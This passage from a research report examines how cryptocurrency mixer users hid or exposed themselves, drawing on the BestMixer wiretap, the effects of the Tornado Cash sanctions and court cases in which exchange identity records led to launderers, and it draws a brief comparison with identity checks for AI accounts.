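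To place an order, a customer entered up to ten payout addresses, a delay for each and a fee. A meter rated the order's "mixing strength", like the meters some websites use for new passwords. The site then created a deposit address, and the customer had 24 hours to send the coins. New customers also received a code they could enter on later visits so that BestMixer would never pay them with their own old coins. The code made customers harder to trace on the ledger, but it also let anyone who could read BestMixer's traffic link their orders.

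Customers had no way to check what the operator recorded or kept. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Bitcoin Mixers* examined 21 public mixers and found that the ones users trusted most lacked the majority of the key security features academics had proposed. It concluded that mixers focused on giving users "a false sense of control".

### What the wiretap recorded

In *Mixed Signals*, Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues (2023) analysed 739 files of traffic from the tap. They worked on the premises of Dutch law enforcement, which replaced every IP address with a code before they saw it. They could therefore tell whether two orders came from the same address, but not what the address was.

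The tap was on intermittently between 18 July 2018 and 22 May 2019, and the researchers had data for 173 of those 309 days. They checked every order against the bitcoin ledger and kept those for which they could confirm both the deposit and the payouts. This left 15,574 transactions worth about $45 million. After estimating the missing days, they put the total for the whole period at roughly $192 million, close to FIOD's figure of at least $200 million. The median transaction was $225, but a few very large ones, up to about $1 million, raised the average to $2,888.

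The transactions came from at most 8,838 users. The researchers identified users by their BestMixer codes, but entering a code was optional, so a returning customer who didn't enter one would be counted as a new user.

The ledger check may also have removed some of the least careful customers. It excluded 3,661 orders because a payout address had received more than one payment within four days, which would happen to any customer who sent several orders to the same address in that time.

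### Which addresses counted as exposed

The researchers looked up the IP addresses in MaxMind's commercial database, which lists each address's internet provider and connection type, and whether it belongs to a known anonymity service. They used 33 dated editions of the database because addresses are reassigned over time.

They counted an address as exposed if MaxMind had no sign of an anonymity service and the connection was home broadband, mobile, dial-up or of unknown type. Somebody usually has a subscription for such a connection, so police can ask the provider for a name. They counted everything else as hidden, including:

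- servers rented from hosting companies, which customers can use to relay their traffic
- virtual private networks (VPNs), which do the relaying as a service
- Tor, free software that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers

BestMixer also ran a version of its site that people could reach only through Tor, and the researchers counted all visits to it as hidden.

Of the 14,085 transactions with usable data, 5,479 (38.9%) came from exposed addresses. About three-quarters of those came from ten countries, led by Germany and the United States. Police can probably obtain subscribers' names in most of these countries.

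The line between hidden and exposed is debatable for 1,444 transactions in the hidden group, for which MaxMind had no sign of an anonymity service. These seem to have come from corporate networks, and someone who uses a mixer from an employer's network is not very well hidden. If all 1,444 were counted as exposed, the exposed share would rise to 49%.

Rented servers accounted for 5,822 transactions, 41% of the total and far more than VPNs. MaxMind may have mistaken some small VPNs for rented servers, and some of the servers may have been hacked rather than rented. A hosting company that had done KYC checks on its customers could give investigators leads on who used some of these addresses. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required such checks for foreign customers of US providers.

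### Three kinds of returning customer

Because a single visit can't show whether somebody hides consistently, the researchers looked at the 1,835 customers of the ordinary site who made more than one transaction with a usable IP address. Of these, 886 (48.28%) hid every time.

That is more than chance would produce if everyone were equally careful. On the ordinary site, 59.7% of transactions came from hidden addresses. Suppose each customer had a 59.7% chance of hiding on every visit, whatever they had done before. The chance of hiding in all of n transactions would be

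0.597ⁿ

which is about 36% for two transactions, 21% for three and 13% for four. Returning customers made at least two, so at most 36% of them should have hidden every time.

The number of returning customers who never hid is even harder to explain by chance. If exposure were random, only 16% of customers with two transactions would have been exposed in both, and an even smaller share of those with three or more would have been exposed every time. The actual share of returning customers exposed every time was at least 36%.

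| Returning customers | Expected by chance, two transactions each | Lower count of mixed users | Higher count of mixed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hidden | 36% | 886 (48%) | 886 (48%) |
| Never hidden | 16% | 787 (43%) | 661 (36%) |
| Mixed | 48% | 162 (9%) | 288 (16%) |

Customers seem to have had settled habits. Returning customers may have been more careful than one-time customers, which would make 59.7% the wrong rate to use, but no single rate fits. For 48% of people to hide in both of two transactions, each would need about a 70% chance of hiding per transaction, and then only 9% would hide in neither. The most consistent customer hid in all 50 of their transactions, which would have about six chances in a trillion of happening if they had hidden at random 59.7% of the time.

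A habit isn't always deliberate. Some people leave a VPN on all day, and others may have placed several orders in one sitting. But a returning customer's first and last recorded transactions were 25 days apart on average.

The table has two counts of mixed users because the published figures don't reconcile. Miedema and colleagues report that 1,048 returning customers hid at least once and 886 always hid, which leaves 162 who only sometimes hid. But they also report 149 customers who started out hidden and were later exposed, and 139 who started out exposed and later hid. Nobody can be in both groups, so together they make 288. They also count 174 customers who hid in every transaction except one, which is again more than 162.

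The researchers don't explain the difference. Some of the counts may have treated transactions without a usable IP address as exposed, which would inflate the number of people who seemed to switch. The safest reading is that about 48% always hid, 36% to 43% never did, and 9% to 16% hid some of the time.

The true share of mixed users is probably higher than the recorded share, because someone who hid whenever the tap was on may have failed to hide while it was off. Also, a customer who forgot both the VPN and the code on the same visit would have looked like two people, one hidden and one exposed.

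Investigators gain less by waiting when customers have settled habits. If slips were random, 99% of customers would expose themselves at least once in ten transactions. With the habits that BestMixer's customers seem to have had, waiting mostly helps to catch the mixed group, because the careless customers are exposed on their first visit and many of the careful ones never are. Over the whole wiretap, 52% of returning customers exposed an address at least once, not much more than the 40% of individual transactions that were exposed.

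It is unclear whether frequent customers became sloppier. The paper reports a strong negative correlation (−0.687) between the number of transactions a customer made and the share that were hidden, but concludes from this that frequent customers reused IP addresses more. The correlation doesn't measure IP address reuse, so two of the figures may have been swapped.

### Larger sums through Tor

The researchers had data on the Tor version for only one week, from 15 to 21 May 2019. In that week, 408 users made 491 transactions through it, averaging $12,455 each. The 775 transactions on the ordinary site averaged $3,857. Tor users also split their payouts among more addresses, an average of 1.66 compared with 1.38 on the ordinary site.

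The gap in average size barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a few huge orders could have caused much of it. Miedema and colleagues say outliers were not responsible, but their evidence is that the average was three times higher, which outliers could also cause. Data from the ordinary site offer some support, since customers with larger transactions there also tended to use more payout addresses, but the correlation was weak (0.231).

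Two-thirds of that week's money went through the Tor version, so exposed customers moved at most a third of it. They probably moved less, since many visitors to the ordinary site were hidden too. An investigator who found every exposed customer would have had leads on many people, but those people would have accounted for a much smaller share of the money.

The Tor data also suggest that 38.9% is too high for BestMixer as a whole. That figure combines 151 days of IP addresses from the ordinary site with one week of Tor traffic. In the week with data on both, Tor accounted for 39% of transactions. If that was typical, only about a quarter of BestMixer's transactions were exposed.

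Of the 408 Tor users, 31 had also used the ordinary site with the same BestMixer code. Some may have used a VPN there, though the researchers don't report how many. Anyone who visited from home without a VPN had linked their Tor transactions to their own broadband line.

### Other precautions that customers skipped

Customers took hiding their IP addresses more seriously than any other precaution. In 81% of transactions they gave only one payout address, although the site encouraged them to give more. BestMixer allowed delays of up to 72 hours, which would have made payments harder to match by timing, but the longest delay the researchers saw was about 28 hours.

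Customers don't seem to have tested the service with a small sum first, either. The researchers looked at 875 returning customers whose first transaction they had probably recorded. For 233 of them, the first transaction was the smallest, which is no more than would be expected if the order were random. The researchers calculated the expected number by adding up each customer's chance, which is one in four for someone who makes four transactions.

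They offer two explanations for this lack of care. Customers couldn't see how BestMixer stored its data, so they may have trusted its promises. Or they may have known the risks and accepted them, since criminals who launder money are used to losing some of it. The second explanation fits the risk of being cheated better than the risk of arrest. A launderer can treat a lost deposit as a business cost, but a VPN costs little and could have reduced the risk of prison.

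### From an exposed address to a person

At least one customer's IP address led to an arrest. In February 2020, FIOD arrested a 31-year-old man from the province of Groningen on suspicion of working with others to launder about €100,000 through BestMixer. Investigators used a bitcoin address to find an IP address, according to *Arrests made in two investigations into money laundering using cryptocurrencies* (2020), a statement from J5, an alliance of five countries' tax enforcement authorities. The information came from the BestMixer investigation, according to NL Times' *Two arrested for money laundering using cryptocurrency; One tied to Bestmixer.io shutdown* (2020).

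FIOD had shared the seized data with the other four countries in November 2019, and J5 said more cases might follow. J5 did not say how many exposed customers investigators had tried to identify, or how many they had found. The 38.9% is the share of transactions that left a lead, so the share that led to a named person must be lower.

Leads from IP addresses often fail. Internet providers delete old records, and some governments won't help foreign police. The subscriber may also be the customer's landlord or parent, or a stranger whose computer the customer hacked. In that last case, the address would lead police to the wrong person, and the customer would count as exposed despite being well hidden.

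Customers who hid their addresses could still be found in other ways. Chainalysis could identify the destination of 63% of the money that left BestMixer. Miedema and colleagues think much of it may have gone to low-risk businesses such as well-known exchanges, which may have had the customers' names on file. The operator's records also show both ends of each order, so mixing the coins would not protect customers once police had those records.

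### Applying the split to other services

Nobody knows what share of BestMixer's customers were criminals. FIOD said "many" of the coins had a criminal origin or destination. Using Chainalysis's labels, the researchers could identify the source of only 11.7% of deposits, and the rest could have come from anyone. They traced 1.39% of all deposits to sources they classed as high-risk, such as darknet markets and ransomware. The customers who always hid may have been mostly professional launderers, or mostly law-abiding people who cared a lot about privacy.

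People who misuse AI could be more or less careful than BestMixer's customers. Everyone who used the mixer was paying to hide something, while many people who misuse a chatbot may never think about being identified. But BestMixer asked for no documents and promised anonymity, and its customers didn't know about the wiretap. A customer who has to show a passport knows that someone is checking, and can prepare or go elsewhere.

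Hiding an IP address every time doesn't make someone a sophisticated misuser either, since a cheap subscription or a free program is enough to do it. Some of the 48% could presumably have got past an identity check too, but the wiretap can't show how many.

The data are also old. Miedema and colleagues acknowledge that arrests and sanctions since 2019 may have made customers more careful. They still expect their findings to apply, because newer mixers offer much the same features. That argument is weak, because customers can change their habits even if the features stay the same. But centralised mixers with ordinary websites did at least survive for years. One of them, Cryptomixer, had allegedly laundered more than €1.3 billion since 2016 (Riehle, *"Cryptomixer" Taken Down*, 2026). German and Swiss authorities shut it down in November 2025 and seized more than 12 terabytes of data (Eurojust,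 *Cryptocurrency mixing service used to launder money taken down*, 2025). If the data include customers' IP addresses, researchers could repeat the BestMixer study to find out whether customers have become more careful.

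## What sanctions and shutdowns did to mixer use

The US Treasury made the Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash illegal for Americans to use in August 2022 and lifted the ban in March 2025. The software kept running unchanged throughout, so changes in its use reflect people's choices. The BestMixer wiretap can't show how that service's customers would have reacted to a ban that left it running.

Sanctions differ from identity checks, but both make a service riskier or more troublesome to use. In both cases, it matters whether the people who leave are the ones the government was worried about.

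### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash is a decentralised mixer, so it has no operator. It consists of smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when somebody sends them a transaction. Since 2020 nobody has been able to change them, including the people who wrote them. There is no server listing who received whose coins for police to seize.

Everybody who uses a pool deposits the same amount. The main pools take 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether (ETH), Ethereum's own coin. Nadler and Schär (2023), in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*, explain the steps, which look like this for a user named Alice:

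1. Alice's software picks two secret random numbers, k and r. It puts them through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and gets C = H₁(k, r).
2. She sends 1 ETH to the 1 ETH pool together with C, and the contract adds C to its public record of deposits.
3. Later she creates a new address. Her software computes a second hash, H₂(k), and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret numbers behind one of the recorded deposits without revealing which one.
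4. The contract checks the proof, and checks that nobody has used H₂(k) before. It then pays 1 ETH to the new address and records H₂(k), so that Alice can't withdraw twice.

A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, so a paid middleman called a relayer usually submits the withdrawal.

The ledger shows every deposit and withdrawal, but not which deposit funded which withdrawal. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) explains that if 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, a withdrawal could plausibly belong to any of them. These 1,000 deposits are called the anonymity set.

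Users' habits can make the set much smaller than it looks. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 depositors withdraw to the same address they paid in from. Anybody can match those 400, so the other 600 have only each other to hide among. Nadler and Schär found that a significant number of users reused addresses this way, though some may have been running tests. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) lists other habits that give observers clues, such as withdrawing immediately or dealing with wallets whose owners are known.

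A thousand deposits can also come from far fewer than a thousand people. In November 2025, sixteen wallets that seemed to follow a single script put in about 107,000 ETH within a day, a third of everything deposited that quarter, according to *Tornado Cash is coming back?* by the blockchain-data company Bitquery. Bitquery also found that hundreds of wallets had used the smallest pool exactly nine times and then stopped. It doesn't know why, but an observer can treat those wallets as a separate, much smaller group.

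### Attempts to undo mixing

Researchers have also looked for ways to follow money through a mixer when the user makes no obvious mistake. de Haan (2025), in *Beyond the Blend*, a master's thesis at Delft, used the records seized from BestMixer, which show the true match between deposits and payouts. De Haan trained a model on the size of each deposit and the way the coins had moved beforehand. The model then predicted which of five things would happen to the coins after mixing:

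- the user split them among many addresses
- the user passed them on in a few large sums
- the user moved them on fairly directly
- they went straight to a service, such as an exchange
- they did not move for 60 days

The model was right in 48% of 3,693 test cases. De Haan compares this with the 20% expected from guessing at random among five classes. But the classes weren't equally common, and always guessing the most common class would have been right 27% of the time. The model beat that too, so the coins' earlier movements contain some information about the later ones.

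The model predicted a pattern but did not identify a user or even an address. If 1,000 payouts could be Alice's and the model picks a class that contains 270 of them, an investigator still has 270 candidates, and about half the time Alice's payout isn't among them. The prediction could help an investigator decide where to look first, but it could not serve as proof.

Tracing companies say they can do better. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* says the company traces money through Tornado Cash using timing, behaviour and the size of the anonymity set, and that its work on the $190 million theft from the service Nomad met a courtroom standard. The company doesn't publish a success rate, and it will naturally advertise the cases it solved.

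### How far use fell

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including hundreds of millions stolen by North Korean hackers. The project's website went down, and Dutch authorities arrested one of its developers within days. In its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the Treasury also called on the wider industry to assess and reduce the risks of mixers.

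Many businesses cooperated. Some exchanges began to block transactions that involved the mixer. Three of the largest relayers processed their last withdrawal within days, and seven of the ten largest never came back, according to Bitquery. The companies that assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks cooperated much less. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the announcement. In its account, users reacted most strongly, and businesses cooperated less the further they were from users.

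Some of these companies carried on for reasons other than money. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics post by two of the same researchers, reports that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees than others. The researchers think the largest companies believed in keeping the network open.

Everyone who counted the transactions found a steep fall, with estimates ranging from about 70% to 97%. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) has the longest comparison of the sanctions period, covering 966 days before the sanctions announcement and the 957 days from then until the delisting.

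| Study | Measure | Periods compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions in the original pools | Not stated | 97% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | Before, and within a month after | More than 90% |
| Bitquery | Deposits | Before, and two months after | About 90% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly transactions | From 2020 to the sanctions, and then to December 2023 | 72% |
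| Liu and colleagues | Deposits | 966 days before, and 957 days after | 72% |

The choice of dates probably explains most of the difference. Use was unusually high in the months before the sanctions and unusually low in the months just after, so comparing only those months shows a bigger fall than comparing longer periods. The 97% figure may compare a peak with a trough. A fall of about three-quarters is the safer figure for the sanctions period as a whole. Some activity would have remained even if every American had obeyed, because the ban applied mainly to Americans.

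Falling cryptocurrency prices directly explain only a small part of the drop in deposits. Bitquery's quarterly data show deposits of $1.42 billion in the second quarter of 2022 and $84.5 million in the fourth, a drop of 94%. Counted in ether, which removes the direct effect of the price, the drop was 90%. A general loss of interest in crypto during the slump doesn't fit the earlier months, because the number of deposits rose by half between the end of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, even as the average price of the ether deposited fell by more than 40%.

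Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is weaker because the sanctions left no similar mixer untouched. Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions fell by 48% across all of Ethereum's privacy services, which they attribute to legal uncertainty. The other services were therefore affected too and can't serve as a clean comparison.

### What happened when the ban ended

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" that the Treasury may block. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

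Deposits rose by 69% from March to April, and the number of wallets making them more than doubled. People deposited about three times as much ether in the second quarter as in the first, although its price had fallen slightly. This increase is good evidence that the ban had been holding use down. Cristodaro and colleagues saw a limited rebound at most, but their data stop in June 2025. By July 2026 Bitquery was recording the mixer's busiest month ever.

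The recovery was smaller than that record suggests. Almost two-thirds of July's deposits went into the 0.1 ETH pool, but they made up only 0.6% of the money deposited. Bitquery counted about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions. The hundred largest supplied 42% of the ether, up from 24%. By August 2026 the pools held 273,304 ETH, more than at any time before the ban, but they offered less anonymity than that total implies because more of the money came from a few large depositors, who are easier to tell apart.

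### Did honest users leave while criminals stayed?

Wu and Bear conclude that "legitimate users, deterred by legal risk, fled" and that criminals adapted. Critics usually make the same complaint about identity checks, so the claim is worth testing. Wu and Bear rely on three figures, each weaker evidence than it first appears.

Before the sanctions, about 14% of depositors had received funds from centralised exchanges, which usually check identities. Afterwards, the share was below 3%. The share funded by addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%.

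These shares depend on a public list of labelled addresses, and an unlabelled depositor isn't necessarily a criminal. An honest customer who worried that an exchange would close their account could have moved the coins to a private wallet first, and would then have counted as unlabelled. The list may also have missed newer exchange addresses. The share of depositors funded by other labelled sources fell from about 10% to about 2%, so exchanges made up nearly 60% of the labelled sources both before and after. If honest exchange customers had been leaving faster than everyone else, that proportion would probably have dropped. The data show most clearly that labels of every kind became rarer.

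Liu and colleagues counted 39,397 depositing addresses before the sanctions and 9,175 during them. Applying Wu and Bear's percentages to these counts gives a rough breakdown. Exchange-funded depositors fell from about 5,500 to fewer than 300, and unlabelled ones from about 30,000 to about 8,700. The fall was steepest among exchange customers, but about 70% of the addresses that disappeared were unlabelled ones that nobody could have classified.

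The second figure is that about 70% of the money in Tornado Cash before the sanctions was not illicit. Wu and Bear credit this estimate to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which published Nadler and Schär's article. But Nadler and Schär only repeated an estimate from analytics firms, citing Chainalysis, that almost 30% was illicit. Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity* reports that Chainalysis found about 18% of $7.6 billion in deposits came from sanctioned entities and 10.5% was stolen. Almost all of the 18% had arrived before those entities were sanctioned.

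The other 70% is therefore money that Chainalysis had not linked to crime, and some of it may have been criminal. But the estimate is a share of dollars, and big thieves deposit far more than ordinary users, so the share of people who were honest could easily have been higher than 70%. The Treasury's figure of "more than $7 billion" laundered, by contrast, covered nearly all the money ever deposited in the mixer.

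The third figure, 78%, is the share of laundering cases on Ethereum during the sanctions in which attackers mainly used Tornado Cash. Liu and colleagues started with 80 security incidents from a database of thefts above $100,000. The attackers returned the money in nine, held on to it in eleven, and laundered it in the other 60. Tornado Cash was their main laundering method in 47 incidents, which is 59% of all 80.

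This is strong evidence that the ban did not stop serious thieves from using the mixer. But Liu and colleagues give no matching figure for the years before the ban, so we can't tell whether thieves used the mixer more or less afterward. The figure is also a share of thieves, so we can't infer much from it about how many of the mixer's users were thieves. Forty-seven incidents could have involved only a small part of the 9,175 addresses.

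According to Liu and colleagues, deposits fell by 71%, from 3.49 million to 1.01 million ETH. If 30% of the earlier deposits were illicit, they came to about 1.05 million ETH, roughly the total deposited afterwards. The figures are therefore consistent with every honest user leaving and every criminal staying, but also with both groups cutting their use by 71%. If criminals had halved their deposits, their share would still have risen from 30% to about 52%.

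Early data suggest that criminals cut back. Chainalysis found that inflows from nearly all categories of user fell after the sanctions, according to CoinGeek. The exceptions were other mixers and scams, and the rise in inflows from scams came mainly from four deposits by a single fraud. The fall in stolen funds might just mean that no comparably large theft followed, because one theft had supplied two-thirds of the stolen funds reaching the mixer in the 60 days before the ban, as Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports. The criminal share of mixing had been growing before the sanctions. Illicit addresses sent 12% of the funds received by all mixers in 2021 and 23% in the first part of 2022, according to Blockworks' *Illicit Crypto Moving to Mixers on Pace to Double in 2022* (2022).

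The claim is probably partly right. Most users left, and many of them must have been honest, while some of the most determined criminals stayed. But nobody has shown that criminals in general were less likely to leave than other users.

### What the sanctions cost criminals

People who kept using the mixer had fewer deposits to hide theirs among. The pools' holdings fell from about 214,000 ETH at the end of June 2022 to 88,000 three months later. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest later held more, on average, than before the sanctions. The largest, the 100 ETH pool, is the one that suits someone laundering a large theft.

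Liu and colleagues examined the three days with the most deposits during the ban. On each day, a single attacker supplied most of the money (77%, 92% and 99.5%). On the last of these days, in August 2024, the Nomad thief deposited 14,509 ETH and everyone else about 72, which left the thief little other money to hide among. TRM Labs says it traced this theft, but doesn't say whether the lack of other deposits helped.

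Chainalysis compared criminals who had used a laundering service sanctioned in 2022 with criminals who hadn't, and estimated that the first group lost about $15 million in revenue in two months, according to CryptoSlate's *Sanctions caused cybercriminals to lose $15M in potential revenue in 2 months*. The average loss was about $750,000 for "cybercriminal administrators", $43,000 for those dealing in stolen funds and $13,300 for scammers, while shops selling stolen data gained about $5,000. The total is small compared with the roughly $625 million stolen from the Ronin network in March 2022. The estimate also covers other services, including Hydra, a darknet market whose servers German police seized on the day it was sanctioned, so not all of the loss came from sanctions.

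Average monthly inflows to Garantex, an exchange based in Russia, instead rose from $621 million to $1.3 billion after the US sanctioned it in April 2022. Chainalysis attributes this to most of its users being in Russia, where the government didn't enforce American sanctions. Many of the worst offenders live in places where penalties can't be enforced, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter them.

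### Where the users went

Some users moved to services that screen funds. In May 2023 Railgun, another privacy service on Ethereum, began checking incoming funds against lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions, and rejecting those that match. A user who passes can later prove it to an exchange without revealing anything else. Privacy Pools, which opened in March 2025, accepts every deposit but makes users prove on withdrawal that their money came from an approved group. By Wu and Bear's count, Railgun's share of mixer transactions on the main Ethereum network grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025, when Tornado Cash had 25% and Privacy Pools 5%.

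Neither service needs to know who its users are. Both depend on outside companies' lists, which can't include a theft nobody has reported yet and might wrongly include honest people. The sanctions had already shown how easily a crude rule can catch innocent people. In the 48 hours after the announcement, somebody sent tiny amounts from Tornado Cash to well-known addresses, whose owners had no way to refuse them. Liu and colleagues calculate that 12 ETH was enough to taint addresses holding at least 9 million ETH. Some services that blocked anyone with a link to the mixer then locked out people who had never used it. Three months later, the Treasury said it would not prioritise such cases.

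Users also test a service's screening with small deposits. Liu and colleagues traced money withdrawn from Tornado Cash and looked at people who then made several deposits at the same service. At Railgun, 75% of them sent a small amount before a larger one, compared with 39% to 49% at four exchanges with compliance rules. People usually skipped this step at services that didn't enforce sanctions. BestMixer's customers had skipped it too, so people seem to take more care when they expect a check. An honest person might also send a test payment to avoid having a large sum frozen.

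Wu and Bear write that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up mixers for bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, and decentralised exchanges, where a program swaps coins without checking anyone's identity. The 78% figure suggests that many thieves used these as well as the mixer. About a third of the tainted money that Liu and colleagues traced out of Tornado Cash left Ethereum over a bridge, and more than a quarter went through decentralised exchanges. Nobody knows how much money skipped the mixer entirely, and it would be just as hard to count how many people switched to an open-weight model after being refused an AI account.

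Total mixer use fell for about two years and then recovered. TRM Labs estimates that mixers on all blockchains took in more than $3 billion a quarter in 2021, roughly $1 billion for much of 2023 and 2024, and nearly $2.7 billion in 2025. Mixers that screen their users account for only part of the recovery. Tornado Cash, which does not screen users, received more than 40% of the money sent to mixers at the end of 2025. Wasabi, a bitcoin service, led in the first half of 2026.

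Wasabi had already survived a shutdown of its own. It arranges CoinJoins, which are joint payments that defeat simple clustering. These need a coordinator, a server that brings the participants together. In June 2024, law enforcement actions led the coordinators for all three leading designs to close: two versions of Wasabi and a rival called Whirlpool. For *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool*, Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues (2026) monitored what happened next by reading the ledger, watching the coordinators and joining the payments themselves.

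The older version of Wasabi stayed shut down, and Whirlpool later resumed with little activity. But independent coordinators soon appeared for the newer version of Wasabi, and its use rose above its pre-shutdown level. One coordinator, kruw.io, came to handle 99% of the coins, more than 46,000 bitcoins in 18 months. The average joint payment had an estimated 70 or more participants. The researchers also found a sizeable coordinator that earlier researchers had missed, which operated from May to November 2024.

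Wasabi users needed only a new server, and the closures didn't make using one illegal. The Tornado Cash sanctions left the software running but put its users at legal risk, which kept most of them away for two and a half years.

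## Court and penalty records of exchange identity checks

Unlike audits of tracing tools and studies of mixers, court filings can show how investigators found a particular person and whether an exchange's identity record, such as a copy of a driving licence, helped. In four well-documented American cases, such a record helped when the culprit had opened an account under a real name, but helped very little otherwise.

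### The account broker in the Twitter hack

On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others, and used them to promise to double any bitcoin people sent. Victims sent about $117,000 in some 415 payments. The intruder, who went by "Kirk", was also selling accounts with short or unusual usernames. A broker called "Chaewon" found buyers on OGUsers, a forum where people trade hijacked accounts. Chaewon charged $250 to change the email address on an account, or $2,500 to $3,000 to hand it over.

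Gambaryan (2020), in *Criminal Complaint*, identified Chaewon a week after the hack. Gambaryan, a criminal investigator at the US tax authority, the IRS, had some luck. Someone had hacked OGUsers that April, and a rival forum had published its database, including private messages and the IP addresses that members logged in from. The trail from there had four steps:

1. In a private message from February 2020, another member told Chaewon which bitcoin address to pay for a video-game username.
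2. On the ledger, that payment came from the same cluster of addresses that sent Kirk about $33,000 on the day of the hack.
3. Chaewon had once logged in from the same IP address as a member called "Mas", and had announced on the forum several times that he was Mas.
4. Coinbase had an account linked to Mas's email address. It was in the name of Mason Sheppard, and Coinbase had a photo of his UK driving licence.

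Tracing the money also pointed to Sheppard, independently of the leak. Chaewon's cluster had exchanged coins with Binance through two accounts, and Binance had a photo of Sheppard holding his licence.

The Justice Department charged Sheppard, a 19-year-old from Bognor Regis in England, and two other people. SecurityWeek reports that one of them, Nima Fazeli, had also verified a Coinbase account with a driving licence in his own name. Fazeli had apparently used the same Florida IP addresses for Coinbase and for Discord, the chat service where Kirk did business.

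Investigators could probably have found Sheppard without the exchanges. His email address contained his first name, and he had logged in through a British broadband company. Agents had also searched the home of a teenager on 21 July who knew Chaewon as "Mason" from the UK. But the exchanges' files gave investigators his surname, photograph and home address within days. Sheppard and Fazeli had opened their exchange accounts in their real names, although they used pseudonyms when dealing in stolen accounts.

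### False and real names in the Bitfinex case

The couple who laundered money from the Bitfinex theft used both false and real names, so their case shows how exchanges handled each. In August 2016 a hacker moved 119,754 bitcoins, then worth about $71 million, out of the exchange Bitfinex. The hacker was Ilya Lichtenstein, who laundered part of the money with his wife, Heather Morgan, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan*.

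In *Statement of Facts*, Janczewski traced the coins from the theft to the couple's accounts. The couple first sent some of them through AlphaBay, a darknet market, because depositing and then withdrawing coins there broke the trail on the ledger. They then moved those coins to exchange accounts they had opened in other people's names.

One American exchange had eight of these accounts, all with email addresses from the same Indian provider. In February and March 2017, its staff asked the holders of seven of them for more identification. Nobody answered, so the exchange froze the accounts, which held about $186,000.

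Two accounts in the names of Russian nationals lasted longer at another exchange. From November 2017 to the spring of 2019 they received about 20,000 monero, a coin designed to hide payment trails, which was all converted to bitcoin. When staff asked one of the holders where the money came from, the holder answered "investments". Staff asked for a bank statement as proof and never heard from the holder again. The exchange froze both accounts, but one was already empty and the other held about $155,000.

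The checks therefore cost the couple about $341,000 but didn't reveal who they were. The checks also came only after the accounts had passed on a lot of money.

Much of that money then went to accounts in the couple's own names. Lichtenstein had opened one of these in January 2015, a year and a half before the theft, and verified it with his California driving licence and a selfie. Stolen coins reached it in early 2017. He used the account to buy gold and had it delivered to his home.

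A third exchange received about $2.9 million in bitcoin from the couple between 2017 and 2021. When its staff asked questions, Lichtenstein said he was a tech entrepreneur who had acquired his first bitcoin in 2011, and Morgan said hers were a gift from her boyfriend, by then her husband. But most of the coins had come from the accounts in Russian names. To discover this, staff would have needed both the ledger and the other exchange's customer records, which investigators could demand.

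An exchange can use an identity check to refuse a bad customer, record the name of one it accepts, or ask questions that expose a lie. In this case the exchanges stopped some of the false accounts, but late, and they missed the lies. They also recorded the couple's real names, which was enough to connect the couple to the theft, though the arrests came five years after the first stolen coins reached Lichtenstein's own account. Janczewski does not explain how investigators followed the coins through AlphaBay. The market closed in July 2017, and its records may have helped.

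Investigators also traced the couple through a cloud company's records. In May 2020 somebody used bitcoin from the laundering chain to buy a $500 Walmart gift card, through an account with a Russian email address. The buyer's IP address belonged to a cloud company in New York, and its records showed that Lichtenstein was renting the address. Morgan then spent part of the card on items for delivery to the couple's home. A compute provider's customer records can therefore help identify somebody, at least if the customer rents in his own name.

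Agents were able to recover most of the coins because Lichtenstein had also made the mistake of storing an encrypted list of the wallet's secret keys in an online account. They copied the account's contents under a search warrant in 2021, decrypted the list on 31 January 2022, and used the keys to seize 94,636 bitcoins, 79% of those stolen, by then worth $3.6 billion. The account also held a folder called "personas" with other people's identity documents, and a list of darknet sellers who seemed to offer passports. Lichtenstein evidently knew how to get more false names, but he still used his own. He and Morgan pleaded guilty to money laundering conspiracy in August 2023, according to the IRS's *Bitfinex hacker sentenced in money laundering conspiracy involving billions in stolen cryptocurrency*.

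### James Zhong's $800 payment

James Zhong hid for much longer and seems to have made a smaller mistake. In September 2012 he stole about 50,000 bitcoins from Silk Road, an early darknet market, by exploiting a flaw in its withdrawal system. The IRS's *Silk Road dark web fraud defendant sentenced following seizure and forfeiture* (2023) describes one instance in which he deposited 500 bitcoins and, less than five seconds later, withdrew 500 bitcoins five times within one second, for a profit of 2,000. He used about nine accounts and gave Silk Road only the information required to open them.

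Zhong then used a decentralised mixer and an overseas exchange to make the bitcoin harder to trace, and he went undetected for years. According to NewsBTC, a cryptocurrency news site, he made a mistake in September 2019, when he sent about $800 in bitcoin to an account in his own name at an exchange that followed KYC rules.

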